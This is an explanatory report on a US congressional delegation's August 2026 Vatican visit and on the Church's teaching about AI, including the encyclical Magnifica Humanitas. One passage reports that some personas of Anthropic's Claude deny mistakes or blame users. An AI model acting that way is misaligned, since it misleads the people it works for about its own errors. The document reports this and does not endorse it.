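# The US congressional visit to Pope Leo XIV on artificial intelligence, August 2026

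## The meeting, the people and the institutions

In August 2026 a bipartisan delegation from the US House of Representatives visited the Vatican during a European trip about security, competition with China and artificial intelligence (AI). Dan Newhouse, a Republican from Washington State, and Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, led the delegation. The members attended Pope Leo XIV's general audience, where Khanna spoke with him about *Magnifica Humanitas*, the Pope's letter on AI. They also met Monsignor Daniel Pacho, a senior official in the Vatican's diplomatic office, and discussed religious freedom in China, values in foreign policy and the danger that AI will concentrate power. The delegation did not represent the Trump administration.

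Most of this account comes from a press release by Ro Khanna's office, *Khanna Co-leads Delegation to Vatican, Discusses Ethical Framework for AI* (2026), dated 21 August, the week after the visit. Some news outlets described the visit in grander terms. Andersen (2026), writing for the Swedish business site Realtid, opened *USA söker sig till påven för etiska råd om AI* ("The US turns to the Pope for ethical advice on AI") by saying that the ethics of AI had become so hard that the United States had now gone to the Pope. The Indian news agency IANS titled its report *Ro Khanna challenges AI giants after Pope talks* (2026).

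The President and the State Department conduct American diplomacy. A congressional delegation can listen, argue and carry ideas home, but it cannot commit the government to anything. The accuracy of the headline "The US asked the Pope for advice" therefore depends on who "the US" was, as well as on whether anybody asked for advice. Only the record of the visit can settle the second question. The administration has its own contact with the Pope, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio met him in May 2026. *Pope Leo, Rubio commit to stronger ties, Vatican says, amid Trump tensions* (Reuters, 2026) reports that this was Leo's first meeting with a member of Trump's cabinet in nearly a year, and that it came while Trump was repeatedly attacking the Pope.

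### The Pope and the two congressmen

Leo XIV is the 267th pope and the first from the United States. According to the Holy See, he was born Robert Francis Prevost in Chicago and became pope in May 2025. House Speaker Mike Johnson sent a bipartisan group led by the Republican French Hill to Leo's inaugural Mass that month, as the Speaker's office announced in *14 bipartisan House members will travel to the Vatican* (2025). Bipartisan House visits to the Vatican were therefore not new by August 2026, though it was more unusual for one to have AI on its agenda.

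Newhouse, a farmer from central Washington, has served in Congress since 2015 and was one of the ten House Republicans who voted to impeach Donald Trump in 2021. He and Khanna have worked together on China before. The Congressional Record lists both men among the sponsors of a bill to authorise sanctions over illicit synthetic narcotics from China.

Khanna's district includes part of Silicon Valley, with the headquarters of Apple and Intel, as the National Catholic Reporter notes. He is a progressive who wants AI regulated and has often favoured dialogue with China. The Star, in *TikTok-ban critic with 'economic patriotism' agenda to lead Democrats* (2026), reports that in 2024 he was the only member of the House's China committee to vote against a bill to force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, and that he travelled to China in September 2025 with three other representatives. He named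 AI safety as one of his main subjects on that trip.

### The Holy See and its audiences

The Holy See is the Pope together with the central government of the Catholic Church. It is based in Vatican City, a small territory in Rome, and people often call it "the Vatican." The Holy See, rather than Vatican City, exchanges ambassadors and signs treaties, and it did so even between 1870 and 1929, when the popes governed no territory. The United States has had full diplomatic relations with the Holy See since 1984.

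States deal with the Holy See as a diplomatic party partly because so many other states do. Legis1's *Congress Examines Vatican's Diplomatic Role as Trump-Pope Feud Erupts* counts 184 nations with diplomats accredited to the Holy See, and notes that it has been a participating state of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe since the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. It offers a visiting government a worldwide network of bishops and diplomats and a hearing among more than a billion Catholics, though it has no army or trade policy to bargain with. In April 2026, a witness before the Helsinki Commission, a US body that monitors the 1975 commitments, described the Holy See's diplomacy as unlike that of any state, according to Catholic World Report's *Holy See's diplomacy stands apart from all other states* (2026).

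The Secretariat of State, the Pope's own office for diplomatic and political affairs, runs this diplomacy. It is separate from the US State Department. Pacho, an under secretary at the Secretariat, is a working diplomat of some seniority. Foreign legislators would ordinarily expect to discuss policy with someone of his rank.

The significance of an encounter with the Pope himself depends on its format. A general audience is his weekly public gathering, normally held on a Wednesday. The Holy See Press Office's *General Audience* (2026) describes the one on 12 August, held in St Peter's Basilica at ten in the morning with pilgrims "from Italy and all over the world". The Pope gives a religious lesson in Italian, summarises it in other languages, greets groups in the crowd, and closes with a prayer and a blessing. Some guests also greet him in person and may have time for a few sentences or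 a gift, but not for negotiations.

A private audience is an appointment with the Pope, and it need not be small or secret. The Press Office publishes the names of those he receives. *Audiences* (2026), its list for 24 August, includes the Nigerian ambassador, the bishops of Belgium and a delegation from the Portuguese military diocese. Four days later Leo received an American charity in the Apostolic Palace, and the Press Office published his greeting as *Audience with a delegation from the Society of Saint Vincent de Paul* (2026).

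Legislators can get such an appointment too. On 21 August, the day of Ro Khanna's press release, Leo received the International Catholic Legislators Network in the Clementine Hall and gave its members a full speech on AI. The House delegation attended the general audience, according to its co-leader, but Khanna's office called the occasion "a meeting with Pope Leo XIV". Other members' staff also used the word. The office of Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, wrote of "a meeting at the Vatican" that same week in *Krishnamoorthi Presents Pope Leo XIV With "Da Pope" Cubs Jersey* (2026).

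### What an encyclical is, and whom it binds

An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from a pope and one of the most authoritative documents he can issue. *Magnifica Humanitas* is Leo's first. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on capital and labour (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). The Vatican published it ten days later. It is about how to protect the human person as AI spreads, and has more than 42,000 words.

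Popes once addressed encyclicals only to bishops and the faithful. In 1963, John XXIII also addressed *Pacem in Terris* to all people of good will, and Leo XIV (2026) does the same in *Magnifica Humanitas*. The Church expects Catholics to give an encyclical serious and respectful assent, which is less than the absolute assent it expects for a defined dogma. An encyclical places no legal duty on governments, companies or non-Catholics such as Khanna, a Hindu who has urged the technology industry to heed *Magnifica Humanitas*.

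Even for Catholics, some parts of the text are more binding than others. Leo writes of a core of unchanging truths, and he insists that the social duties attached to private property are Church doctrine, not just theological opinion. He claims much less authority for practical applications. He writes that the Church does not take over the functions of the state or supply technical solutions, and that on many specific questions it offers no definitive opinion and wants experts to debate. A Catholic senator is therefore much freer to vote against a particular AI bill than to deny that all people have equal worth.

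### Five principles for judging AI

The encyclical belongs to Catholic social teaching, the principles on economic and political life that popes have developed since *Rerum Novarum* in 1891. In his speech to the Catholic legislators, published as *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting* (2026), Leo named five of them as the "sure criteria" for judging AI: human dignity, the common good, the universal destination of goods, subsidiarity and solidarity. In the encyclical he adds social justice, meaning a social order's capacity to let everyone, especially the weakest, live decently.

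Human dignity is the equal worth that every person has simply by existing. Leo XIV distinguishes it from other senses of the word, which refer to a person's moral conduct, living conditions or self-respect and can rise and fall. Human dignity in the basic sense stays the same because nobody earns it. He calls the notion that people must justify their worth by being efficient "particularly insidious". An employer makes this mistake by using software to rank staff by output and then treating the ranking as a measure of each person's worth.

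The Church defines the common good as the conditions of social life that allow people, alone and in groups, to flourish more fully. Leo stresses that nobody can calculate it by adding up private benefits, because part of it exists only between people. A chatbot might please all its users and still damage the public debate they depend on, and a user satisfaction survey would not show that damage.

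The universal destination of goods, the principle that the world's goods are meant for everyone, is the least familiar of the five principles and probably the most uncomfortable for technology companies. Catholic teaching recognises a right to private property but ranks it below everyone's claim to what they need. Leo extends the principle from land and water to patents, algorithms, digital platforms, infrastructure and data. On his account, if a handful of firms hold the data and computing power behind advanced AI and give others no adequate access, they violate the principle even if they acquired what they own lawfully.

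Subsidiarity is the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level able to make them well. Pius XI set it out systematically in 1931, and Americans usually hear it used as an argument against central government. Leo argues that in digital life, large companies have replaced the state as the highest level, setting the terms of access and visibility for everyone else. He asks for independent checks, open algorithms and ways to appeal. By this reasoning, if a school district brings in an AI tutor, its teachers and parents should have a say in how the children use it, instead of the supplier deciding alone through its default settings.

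Solidarity means recognizing that each person's future depends on everyone else's, and being firmly committed to acting on that. Leo observes that digital networks already connect people, but he uses the word only for connections that people consciously accept as a responsibility. On this view, governments and companies making decisions about AI should weigh the effects on other peoples and on future generations. For example, a rich country that sells AI systems to a poor one would have to ask whether it is making the buyer permanently dependent.

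Leo wants readers to take the principles together, because each corrects another. He writes that subsidiarity without solidarity becomes the mere protection of particular interests, and that solidarity without subsidiarity becomes a kind of welfare that teaches nobody responsibility. Even together, the principles do not determine what a legislator should put in a bill. Two lawmakers could both quote the Pope on the universal destination of goods and still propose different policies, such as publicly owned computing centres or a duty on companies to share data.

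In his press release, Khanna described the Pope's framework as resting on "two fundamental principles: human dignity and equality". Equality is not one of the five, but Leo writes at length about the equal dignity of all human beings, so the summary is fair, although it leaves out the Pope's claim about property.

### The House Select Committee on China

Khanna made the trip as ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) of the House Select Committee on Strategic Competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party. The House created the committee on 10 January 2023 to examine economic and security competition with China, according to Wikipedia's *United States House Select Committee on Strategic Competition*. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chairs it. Khanna became its top Democrat in January 2026, replacing Krishnamoorthi, who had held the post for three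 years, as Northey (2026) reported in *Khanna becomes top Dem on minerals-focused China panel*. The committee holds hearings, investigates and recommends policy, but it cannot send bills to the House floor, as standing committees can.

The House Select Committee on the CCP deals with AI mainly as part of the contest over who builds the strongest systems. In April 2026 it held a hearing on how China acquires advanced AI despite American export controls. *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026), a release from the committee's Democrats, records that Khanna asked there about distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The delegation also discussed distillation in Vatican City with an AI expert whom Khanna's office did not name.

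The committee also deals with the possibility that Washington and Beijing will have to cooperate. In September, a congressional hearing considered the case for a binding and verifiable agreement between the two countries on catastrophic AI risks, according to Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP. A China committee also has a separate reason to visit the Holy See, which is religious freedom. The Holy See has had a provisional agreement with Beijing on the appointment of bishops since 2018.

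A ranking member's powers are modest. He can question witnesses, direct the minority's staff and write letters. On 13 August, the week of the Vatican visit, Khanna wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. He asked why it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation's (CAISI) Lack* (2026), from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats.

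As a ranking member, Khanna could ask questions but could not compel answers. House rules allow a committee to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents, and to delegate that power to its chair. A ranking member cannot issue one alone. The chief executives of the eight technology companies that Khanna wrote to after the visit were therefore free not to reply.

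## How the Vatican became a voice on AI, 2020 to May 2026

When Khanna wrote to the eight companies, Vatican officials had been talking with the technology industry for about ten years. The first public document from these talks was the Rome Call for AI Ethics of 28 February 2020. It came from the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican institute that applies Catholic teaching on human life to new science and had earlier taken positions on stem cells, gene editing and cloning.

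### The Rome Call

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) is a few pages long and ends with six principles:

- Transparency: AI systems must, in principle, be explainable.
- Inclusion: developers must consider the needs of all human beings, so that everyone can benefit.
- Responsibility: those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly.
- Impartiality: nobody should create bias or act on it.
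- Reliability: AI systems must work reliably.
- Security and privacy: AI systems must be secure and respect their users' privacy.

The text introduces the word "algor-ethics" for the practice of building such principles into an algorithm from the start of its design. It also proposes a "duty of explanation", which would cover a system's purpose as well as its criteria. For example, a bank that used AI to refuse a loan would have to tell the applicant which data counted and what the bank had set the system to achieve. On some points the text calls for law, and it singles out facial recognition as a technology that needs new regulation.

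The Pontifical Academy for Life's leaflet *Rome Call for AI Ethic* (2024) lists the first signatories as Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, the academy's president; Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; John Kelly III, an executive vice president of IBM; Dongyu Qu, head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization; and Paola Pisano, Italy's innovation minister. *In A.I., what would Jesus do?* (Kahn, 2020), a Fortune report from the day of the signing, names David Sassoli, then president of the European Parliament, and does not mention Pisano, but the academy's own list is the better authority.

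Many bodies had published AI principles by 2020. The Rome Call differed in who signed it. One person quoted in The Wall Street Journal's *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics* (2020) knew of no earlier case of a big technology company receiving such an invitation. But the signatories committed to very little. The 2020 text creates no inspector, complaints procedure or penalty, and its sponsors only "express their desire to work together" to promote the principles. The Rome Call website now has firmer wording, under which signatories commit to comply and AI systems must be understandable to all.

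Kahn pointed out how much the principles left open. They did not specify whether a system had to be explainable to its makers, its users or the people it affected, and some of the most effective systems were very hard for anyone to interpret. Researchers also did not agree on a standard for reliability. A company could therefore sign in good faith without changing anything it did. Facebook, Google and Amazon had not signed. Microsoft had signed shortly after winning a large Pentagon cloud contract, and neither it nor IBM had said whether it would police what customers ran on its servers.

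### Francis at the G7

Pope Francis took the Vatican's discussion of AI beyond companies to governments. On 14 June 2024 he became the first pope to take part in a summit of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, at Borgo Egnazia in southern Italy. Speakers had a time limit, so he read only part of his five pages, but the full text went into the official record, according to the US bishops' conference article *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7*.

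Francis (2024), in *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia*, described AI as a tool, though an unusual one. Unlike a knife, which does only what the person holding it makes it do, an AI system can adapt to its task and select the means to a goal without human input. Francis called this selection, made by fixed criteria or statistical inference, a "choice". He reserved the word "decision" for weighing a choice practically, with wisdom and in view of its consequences for others, which he thought only people can do. He concluded that people must always keep the decision, even in an emergency, because human dignity depends on it.

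Francis's main example was software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. The program predicts whether the prisoner will reoffend, using categories that may include ethnic origin and credit rating, and even an unpaid parking fine from years ago can affect the result. Francis objected that people develop and can surprise everyone, which a prediction from categories cannot take into account. He also saw that a court can let the software decide without meaning to. A judge who nearly always follows its prediction provides little safeguard, so a law that merely requires human involvement would not meet his concern.

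He applied the same reasoning to war. He asked governments to reconsider and ultimately ban lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being," he wrote. He did not define the weapons or say how much human control would be enough, and any treaty would have to do both.

Francis's account of the technology was weaker than his argument about decisions. He told the leaders that generative AI is not really generative, because it repeats ideas it finds in its data and develops no new ones. Seven months later, the Vatican described AI systems as able to suggest new solutions that their programmers had not anticipated. His argument about decisions still holds, because if a machine can produce new ideas, people have more reason to settle who answers for acting on them. Francis left that work to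 politicians, saying that everyone should use AI well but that it was up to politics to create the conditions for doing so.

### *Antiqua et Nova*

The correction appears in *Antiqua et Nova* ("ancient and new"), a long doctrinal note of 28 January 2025. Two Vatican departments wrote it, one for doctrine and one for culture and education. It is the Vatican's fullest statement on AI before the encyclical, but it has less authority than an encyclical.

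The two departments begin with the word "intelligence". Computer scientists call a system intelligent if it produces the right outputs. A machine passes the Turing test, for example, if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's, however it generates its answers. In the Catholic tradition, intelligence belongs to the whole person. It includes both step-by-step reasoning and the direct grasp of a truth, and it grows through a person's body, relationships and history. The departments write that people learn from an illness or a reconciliation in ways that no device working only with data can match. They conclude that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, and that it is a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it.

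Much of this conclusion follows from the definition. If intelligence is by nature the faculty of an embodied person with a soul, no test score could show that a machine has it, and a reader who defines intelligence by performance will not be persuaded. The Vatican also has a practical reason to insist on the distinction, because people who treat human and machine intelligence as equivalent may come to value human beings for the work they can do. The departments answer that an unconscious patient or a suffering old person has the same dignity as anyone else, which a secular reader can accept without accepting the theology of the soul.

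The section on responsibility depends even less on theology. The departments argue that only a person can be a moral agent, so a person must always answer for what an AI system does. They acknowledge that this is difficult, because it is hard to reconstruct how deep neural networks reach their results, and harm may appear only much later. They propose assigning responsibility at every stage, from the developer to the user. They hold that someone who gives a task to an AI system and follows its results remains responsible for the power handed over. They want decisions about a patient's treatment always to stay with a human being. They also warn that people may lose control of systems that learn more and more independently, and that a few powerful companies control the main applications.

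On work, the departments see possible gains in productivity, skills and new kinds of jobs. They also describe workplaces where employees have to keep up with machines, lose their skills and work under automated surveillance. If employers use AI to replace workers, a few people may benefit greatly while many become poorer. The departments therefore want AI to assist human judgment, and they say technical progress should not aim to replace more and more human work. They see work as a way to grow, build relationships and share responsibility for the world, as well as to earn a wage. By that reasoning, generous benefits for displaced workers would solve only part of the problem. The note contains no proposal for a tax, quota or law to address the rest.

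### A new Leo and another industrial revolution

Francis died in April 2025, and the cardinals elected Leo XIV on 8 May. Two days later, he told them he had chosen his name mainly because Leo XIII had addressed "the social question" of the first great industrial revolution in *Rerum Novarum* (Leo XIV, 2025, *Meeting with the College of Cardinals*). He said the Church now offered its social teaching in response to another industrial revolution and to AI, which posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour".

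*Pope Leo XIV to launch his first encylical*, an Associated Press report (Winfield, 2026), lists the subjects of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum* as workers' rights, the limits of capitalism, and what states and employers owed to workers. Leo XIII defended fair wages and the right to form trade unions. By choosing that letter as his model, the new Pope put work and wages at the centre of the AI question, whereas many computer scientists would have started with the technology.

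The first large gathering of technology executives in Rome under the new Pope came six weeks later, at the Second Annual Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics and Corporate Governance on 19 and 20 June 2025. The second day took place in the Apostolic Palace. Duffy and Lamb report in *Pope Leo calls for an ethical AI framework*, for CNN, that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM, Meta and Palantir sent representatives. Archbishop Edgar Peña Parra, whose post resembles that of a chief of staff to the Pope, was among the Vatican officials there.

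In a written message, Leo told the participants to judge the benefits and risks of AI by a single standard, the integral development of the person and of society, meaning people's material, intellectual and spiritual good (Leo XIV (2025), in *Message of the Holy Father to participants in the Second Annual Conference*). He worried most about children. He wrote that no generation has had such quick access to information, but that access to data is not intelligence and young people need their elders' help to reach mature judgment. The message was milder than Francis's speech to the G7. Leo did not call for a ban or a law, and he asked the companies for nothing that anyone could later check.

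In May 2026 Leo also approved an Inter-Dicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence (a dicastery is a Vatican department), which some news outlets called a study group. The founding order, *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (Czerny, 2026), lists seven member bodies: four departments, including those for doctrine and communication, and three pontifical academies. Cardinal Michael Czerny's department for human development coordinates the commission for the first year. The commission is meant to help its members share information about their AI projects, including policies on using AI inside the Holy See.

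The commission is therefore mainly a coordinating body. It has no power over companies, and it did not write the encyclical, which Leo had signed a month before the commission first met on 17 June. At that meeting, members discussed mapping existing projects, drafting guidelines for the Holy See's own use of AI and perhaps setting up a website, according to *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026), published by the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development. They also wanted open dialogue with scientists and businesses.

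### Father Benanti, Bishop Tighe and the companies

Such dialogue had long depended on a few individuals, including Father Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised Francis on AI and met the House delegation in August 2026. Sapienza University of Rome's *Sapienza joins Rome Call for AI Ethics* lists him as a lecturer at the Pontifical Gregorian University and a corresponding member of the Pontifical Academy for Life, the body behind the Rome Call. He has also served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI and chaired an Italian government commission on AI and the news media. He therefore knows how both governments and the Church approach AI, which makes him a natural person for visiting legislators to meet. His posts are advisory and academic, and he does not speak for the Holy See as a diplomat like Pacho does.

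Bishop Paul Tighe, the secretary of the Vatican's culture and education department, has dealt more directly with Silicon Valley. Religion News Service's *Inside the unlikely Vatican-Anthropic relationship that's reshaping the AI ethics debate* (2026) traces the contacts to about 2016, when Church officials and technology leaders began to meet in Rome for the "Minerva Dialogues". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, took part. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had private audiences with Francis. Tighe also spoke at technology festivals and visited Santa Clara University, a Jesuit university in Silicon Valley.

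Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, joined these conversations late. In October 2025 a colleague put the theologian Charles Camosy in touch with Christopher Olah, an Anthropic co-founder and an atheist, who was looking for Catholic voices on the ethics of AI. Camosy contacted Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara, and Green visited the company in December with Father Brendan McGuire, a Silicon Valley priest. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new "constitution" for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave. The company named Green, McGuire and Tighe among the outside commenters. Tighe was a serving Vatican official and had co-written *Antiqua et Nova*.

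In late March, about 15 Christian thinkers met Anthropic staff in San Francisco. They discussed Claude's different "personas", some of which deny mistakes or blame the user, and some of the visitors suggested giving the model something like confession. Green reasoned that text from the internet contains little forgiveness, so a model trained on it may not learn that forgiveness is possible. The outcome of the meetings is less clear. In Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, Green said that everyone at his session wanted to listen, but that participants were left wondering what to do with what they had heard.

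### Olah at the launch of the encyclical

On 25 May 2026 Olah spoke at the presentation of *Magnifica Humanitas*. Winfield explains that the Vatican normally holds such events in its press room and that popes do not usually attend. It held this one in its main auditorium, and Leo gave a speech. The other speakers were three cardinals and two theologians.

Olah (2026) argued in *Address by Christopher Olah* that AI laboratories cannot be trusted to correct themselves, however sincere their staff are. Every leading laboratory, including his own, has to stay commercially viable and keep up with the research frontier. Geopolitical pressure, pride and ambition also influence its decisions. He wanted critics who are free of those pressures and understand the technology well enough to tell the laboratories when they are failing. He thanked the Church for taking up that work.

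He then asked the Church to consider three questions. The first was how to share the gains from AI with poor countries if it displaces labour on a very large scale, since a few rich nations control its development and no mechanism exists for spreading the benefits. The second was what a flourishing life would look like for people and families once AI is everywhere. The third was about the models themselves. Olah said his team, which studies their internal structure, had found evidence of introspection and internal states that function like joy, fear or grief, though he did not claim to know what this means. He was treating as open a question that *Antiqua et Nova* had largely closed. He spoke beside Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, whose department had helped write that document.

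Critics had objected to the invitation before Olah spoke. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports the complaint that the Vatican was tacitly endorsing a technology giant. Others spoke of "pope-washing", in which a company appears beside a moral authority so that the public overlooks the company's faults. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, told reporters in Rome that the concern was valid. He credited Anthropic with doing things its rivals did not, but feared that its presence would seem to endorse the view that superintelligent AI is acceptable as long as its makers can understand what it is thinking. He believes nobody yet knows how to control such systems.

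Anthropic had a mixed record. It had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of training its models on pirated books. It had also not signed the Rome Call, although Microsoft, IBM and Cisco had, as the National Catholic Reporter (2026) pointed out. In its favour, it had lost a Pentagon contract because it would not let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and fourteen Catholic scholars backed it in court. Anthropic did not go as far as Francis, who had called for a ban on autonomous weapons. It objected that current technology was too unreliable for them but did not rule them out permanently.

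Neither side gave a full public answer to the charge. Anthropic declined to comment to Religion News Service, and on its website it described the speech only as part of an effort to widen the conversation about AI (Olah (2026), in *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*). The National Catholic Reporter could not establish why the Vatican had chosen Anthropic. According to Hedges (2026), in *Religious Authority and the Global Conversation on Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, unnamed insiders later said Olah was there to show that the Pope was serious about engaging the wider world. Father Ricky Manalo, who has taken part in Church forums with AI developers, warned against seeing the invitation as a blessing on the company.

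Others close to the talks defended them. Green called Anthropic's interest sincere. Camosy thought Anthropic gave the encyclical credibility, rather than the reverse, because a leading AI developer would make Silicon Valley take it seriously. Both men had worked with the company and supported it in court, so they were well informed but hardly neutral. Green also recalled that the ethics materials he and his colleagues had prepared with Google and other firms in 2018 often had little visible effect. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, doubted that sincerity was the right test. She preferred to ask whether a company's conduct is ethical and what its business model rewards.

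Her test also exposes a weakness in Olah's proposal. Outside critics still need access to the laboratory, which decides whom to invite and what to show them. A theologian who wants to be invited back therefore has a small incentive to hold back criticism. The Vatican depends on Anthropic less than an individual adviser does, and Leo did not soften his text for the occasion. He criticised the concentration of AI in private hands and wrote that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people determine its morality. That point applies directly to Anthropic, which writes its own model's constitution. Fortune (2026) reported that Olah welcomed the criticism.

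## What the Pope's encyclical says about AI, work, inequality and dignity

*Magnifica Humanitas* has 245 numbered points in five chapters, with an introduction and a conclusion. The first two chapters cover the history and then the principles of the tradition that *Rerum Novarum* began. Leo first examines AI closely at no. 97, about two fifths of the way through. Chapter three is about technology and power, chapter four about truth, work and freedom, and chapter five about war. First Things' *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?* called the letter "sprawling", and the mathematician Olle Haggstrom wrote in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI* that the early chapters seemed obligatory. But Leo's objections to particular uses of AI depend on claims about human beings that he defends in those chapters, and the objections can look arbitrary without them.

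In nos. 7–10, Leo contrasts two biblical building projects. In Genesis, people who share one language start a tower to reach heaven and make a name for themselves, and God scatters them. In the fifth century BC, Nehemiah returns to the ruins of Jerusalem and organises its people to rebuild the walls. In *Pope Leo’s First AI Encyclical*, a sympathetic guide for readers outside the Church, John-Clark Levin reads the contrast as one between central direction and shared responsibility. Leo assigns everyone a section of the wall and names scientists, entrepreneurs, workers, teachers and legislators among the builders.

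The comparison is about who decides what to build and whom the result will serve. It is not an argument against ambitious technology, since both projects are ambitious. By this standard, a laboratory that secretly trained a model to dominate its rivals would be building Babel even if the model later cured diseases.

### Why Leo wants AI governed

Leo spreads his case for governing AI over the introduction and the first three chapters. It has five premises and a conclusion:

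1. Technology is not in itself an enemy of humanity. People have always made tools, and doing so is an exercise of human freedom.
2. Technology is never neutral, because it takes on the character of those who design, finance, regulate and use it.
3. With AI, those people are mainly in private companies, often transnational ones, with more resources than many governments have.
4. Nobody fully understands how current AI systems work, including the people who design them.
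5. Every person has the same dignity, and technical progress should serve everyone.
6. Companies should therefore not settle the purposes of AI by themselves, and society needs ways to direct and limit it.

The second premise, that AI reflects its makers' priorities, could not support the conclusion alone. Spreadsheets also reflect their makers' priorities, and few people want special rules for them. The third and fourth premises explain why AI might need such rules. If a small group controls a powerful technology that it does not fully understand, outsiders have good reason to ask for a say, even if the group means well.

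Leo defends the fourth premise in no. 98, where he writes that developers have "cultivated" AI systems more than they have "built" them. Developers set up a training process in which the system's abilities grow, so they often cannot say which part of the finished model produces a given answer. Levin calls this the most important fact for anyone who wants sound intuitions about AI, and gives Leo great credit for explaining it to a worldwide audience.

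In *The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI*, the legal scholar Anna Su (2026) argues that AI may change the people who are choosing between Babel and Jerusalem. Leo, by contrast, treats the choice as free and assumes throughout that human nature stays the same whichever they choose. Su cites Thomas Aquinas, who held that virtues such as patience and courage grow through repeated practice and fade without it. Someone who lets AI make hard decisions gets less practice in making them, and may later be a worse judge of how far to rely on AI. Her point strengthens Leo's case for acting early, but it also means he cannot count on people keeping the judgment he asks them to use.

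### What "disarming" AI means

In no. 110, Leo writes that AI needs to be "disarmed". His concern includes weapons but is broader. According to Su, he means that people should give up the mentality of domination in the pursuit of geopolitical or commercial power. He therefore objects to the race for stronger algorithms and larger datasets, whether armies or companies are running it. He does not want to abolish AI, and he compares it to nuclear energy, which he says must serve everyone.

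Races of this kind are hard to stop by moral appeal, because a competitor that would prefer a slower pace may still refuse to slow down alone and let its rivals gain. At the launch, Olah described much the same pressures on AI laboratories. Leo therefore also asks for a shared framework, including an international one, to curb the technological arms race. Governments would have to negotiate the limits, inspections and penalties for cheating that any such agreement would need.

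The nuclear comparison makes that work look easier than it is. Inspectors can count fuel rods and visit reactors, but anyone who obtains a trained AI model can copy it like any other file. Levin takes the passage as direct support for international efforts to ensure the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly superhuman abilities. The passage is compatible with those efforts, but Leo never mentions AGI.

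Leo also connects disarmament with truth. The US bishops' conference report *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* quotes his warning at the launch that peace is at risk "when technology weakens our critical sense". A government can more easily lead people into a war if they cannot tell a real video of an atrocity from a fake one. As a remedy, Leo proposes in chapter four of the encyclical an education that teaches people to distinguish true from false.

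### Responsibility for decisions

Leo's moral principle about decisions follows from no. 99, where he writes that AI systems have no moral conscience, do not judge good and evil, and cannot bear responsibility for consequences. A person must therefore answer for what the system does, as *Antiqua et Nova* had already argued.

The Pope's most specific policy requests concern war. He wants a human to remain in the chain of decisions that leads to a killing, a record of that chain, and a particular person to hold ultimate responsibility. A human in the chain can refuse, the record lets a court reconstruct what happened, and a named person cannot blame the software or a committee. He also asks for transparency and accountability when AI is used in public life, and he objects to opaque algorithms.

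Leo also wants people kept in charge because, he writes, automated systems have no compassion, mercy or forgiveness, and no hope that people can change. A person who hears a case can make an exception that nobody foresaw when setting the rules. The argument recalls Francis's example of the prisoner and the parking fine.

However, discretion also harms some people, because an official who can show mercy can also show favouritism, which tends to benefit those with money, confidence or the right accent. Fixed rules applied equally to everyone may protect a poor applicant better than a sympathetic interview would. This weakens the assumption that a human decision will be kinder, but the principle of responsibility still holds, since a person can answer for a strict rule as well as for a lenient judgment. A sensible compromise would be to let the rules decide ordinary cases and give everyone the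 right to take an unusual case to a person.

### Why a job is more than income

Leo XIV describes a society that treats efficiency as the ultimate measure of value (nos. 92–93). In chapter four, he warns that work risks losing its human and relational value when efficiency becomes the main criterion. His moral principle is that work exists for the people who do it, as well as for what they produce. John Paul II made a similar argument in his 1981 encyclical on labour.

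The reason is integral development, a standard Leo presented to technology executives in 2025, which holds that meeting one human need cannot make up for neglecting another. Levin explains that no amount of food can make up for a lack of love, or love for a lack of food. Benefit payments likewise replace only a worker's lost wages, not their colleagues or the skill that others depended on. Leo also wants societies to stop using gross domestic product as their main measure of prosperity, because it does not account for such things or for questions of justice.

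Haggstrom accepts much of Leo's caution but thinks he oversimplifies the question of automation and work. Automation has driven economic growth for two centuries, and Haggstrom thinks Leo does not properly weigh that benefit against the harm to displaced workers. Haggstrom also asks whether society should still revolve around wage labour once technology can free people from it. Leo clearly believes it should, but Haggstrom finds his reasoning superficial.

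Given this objection, Leo's principle shows only that everyone needs a way to contribute, which need not be a paid job. The goods he associates with work do not come only from employers. A person who raises children, looks after a dying parent or runs a food bank also has companions, skills and people who rely on them. To show that everyone needs a paid job, Leo would have to add that most adults have no other dependable way to contribute. That is plausible today, when status and pensions usually depend on employment, but a society could change those arrangements.

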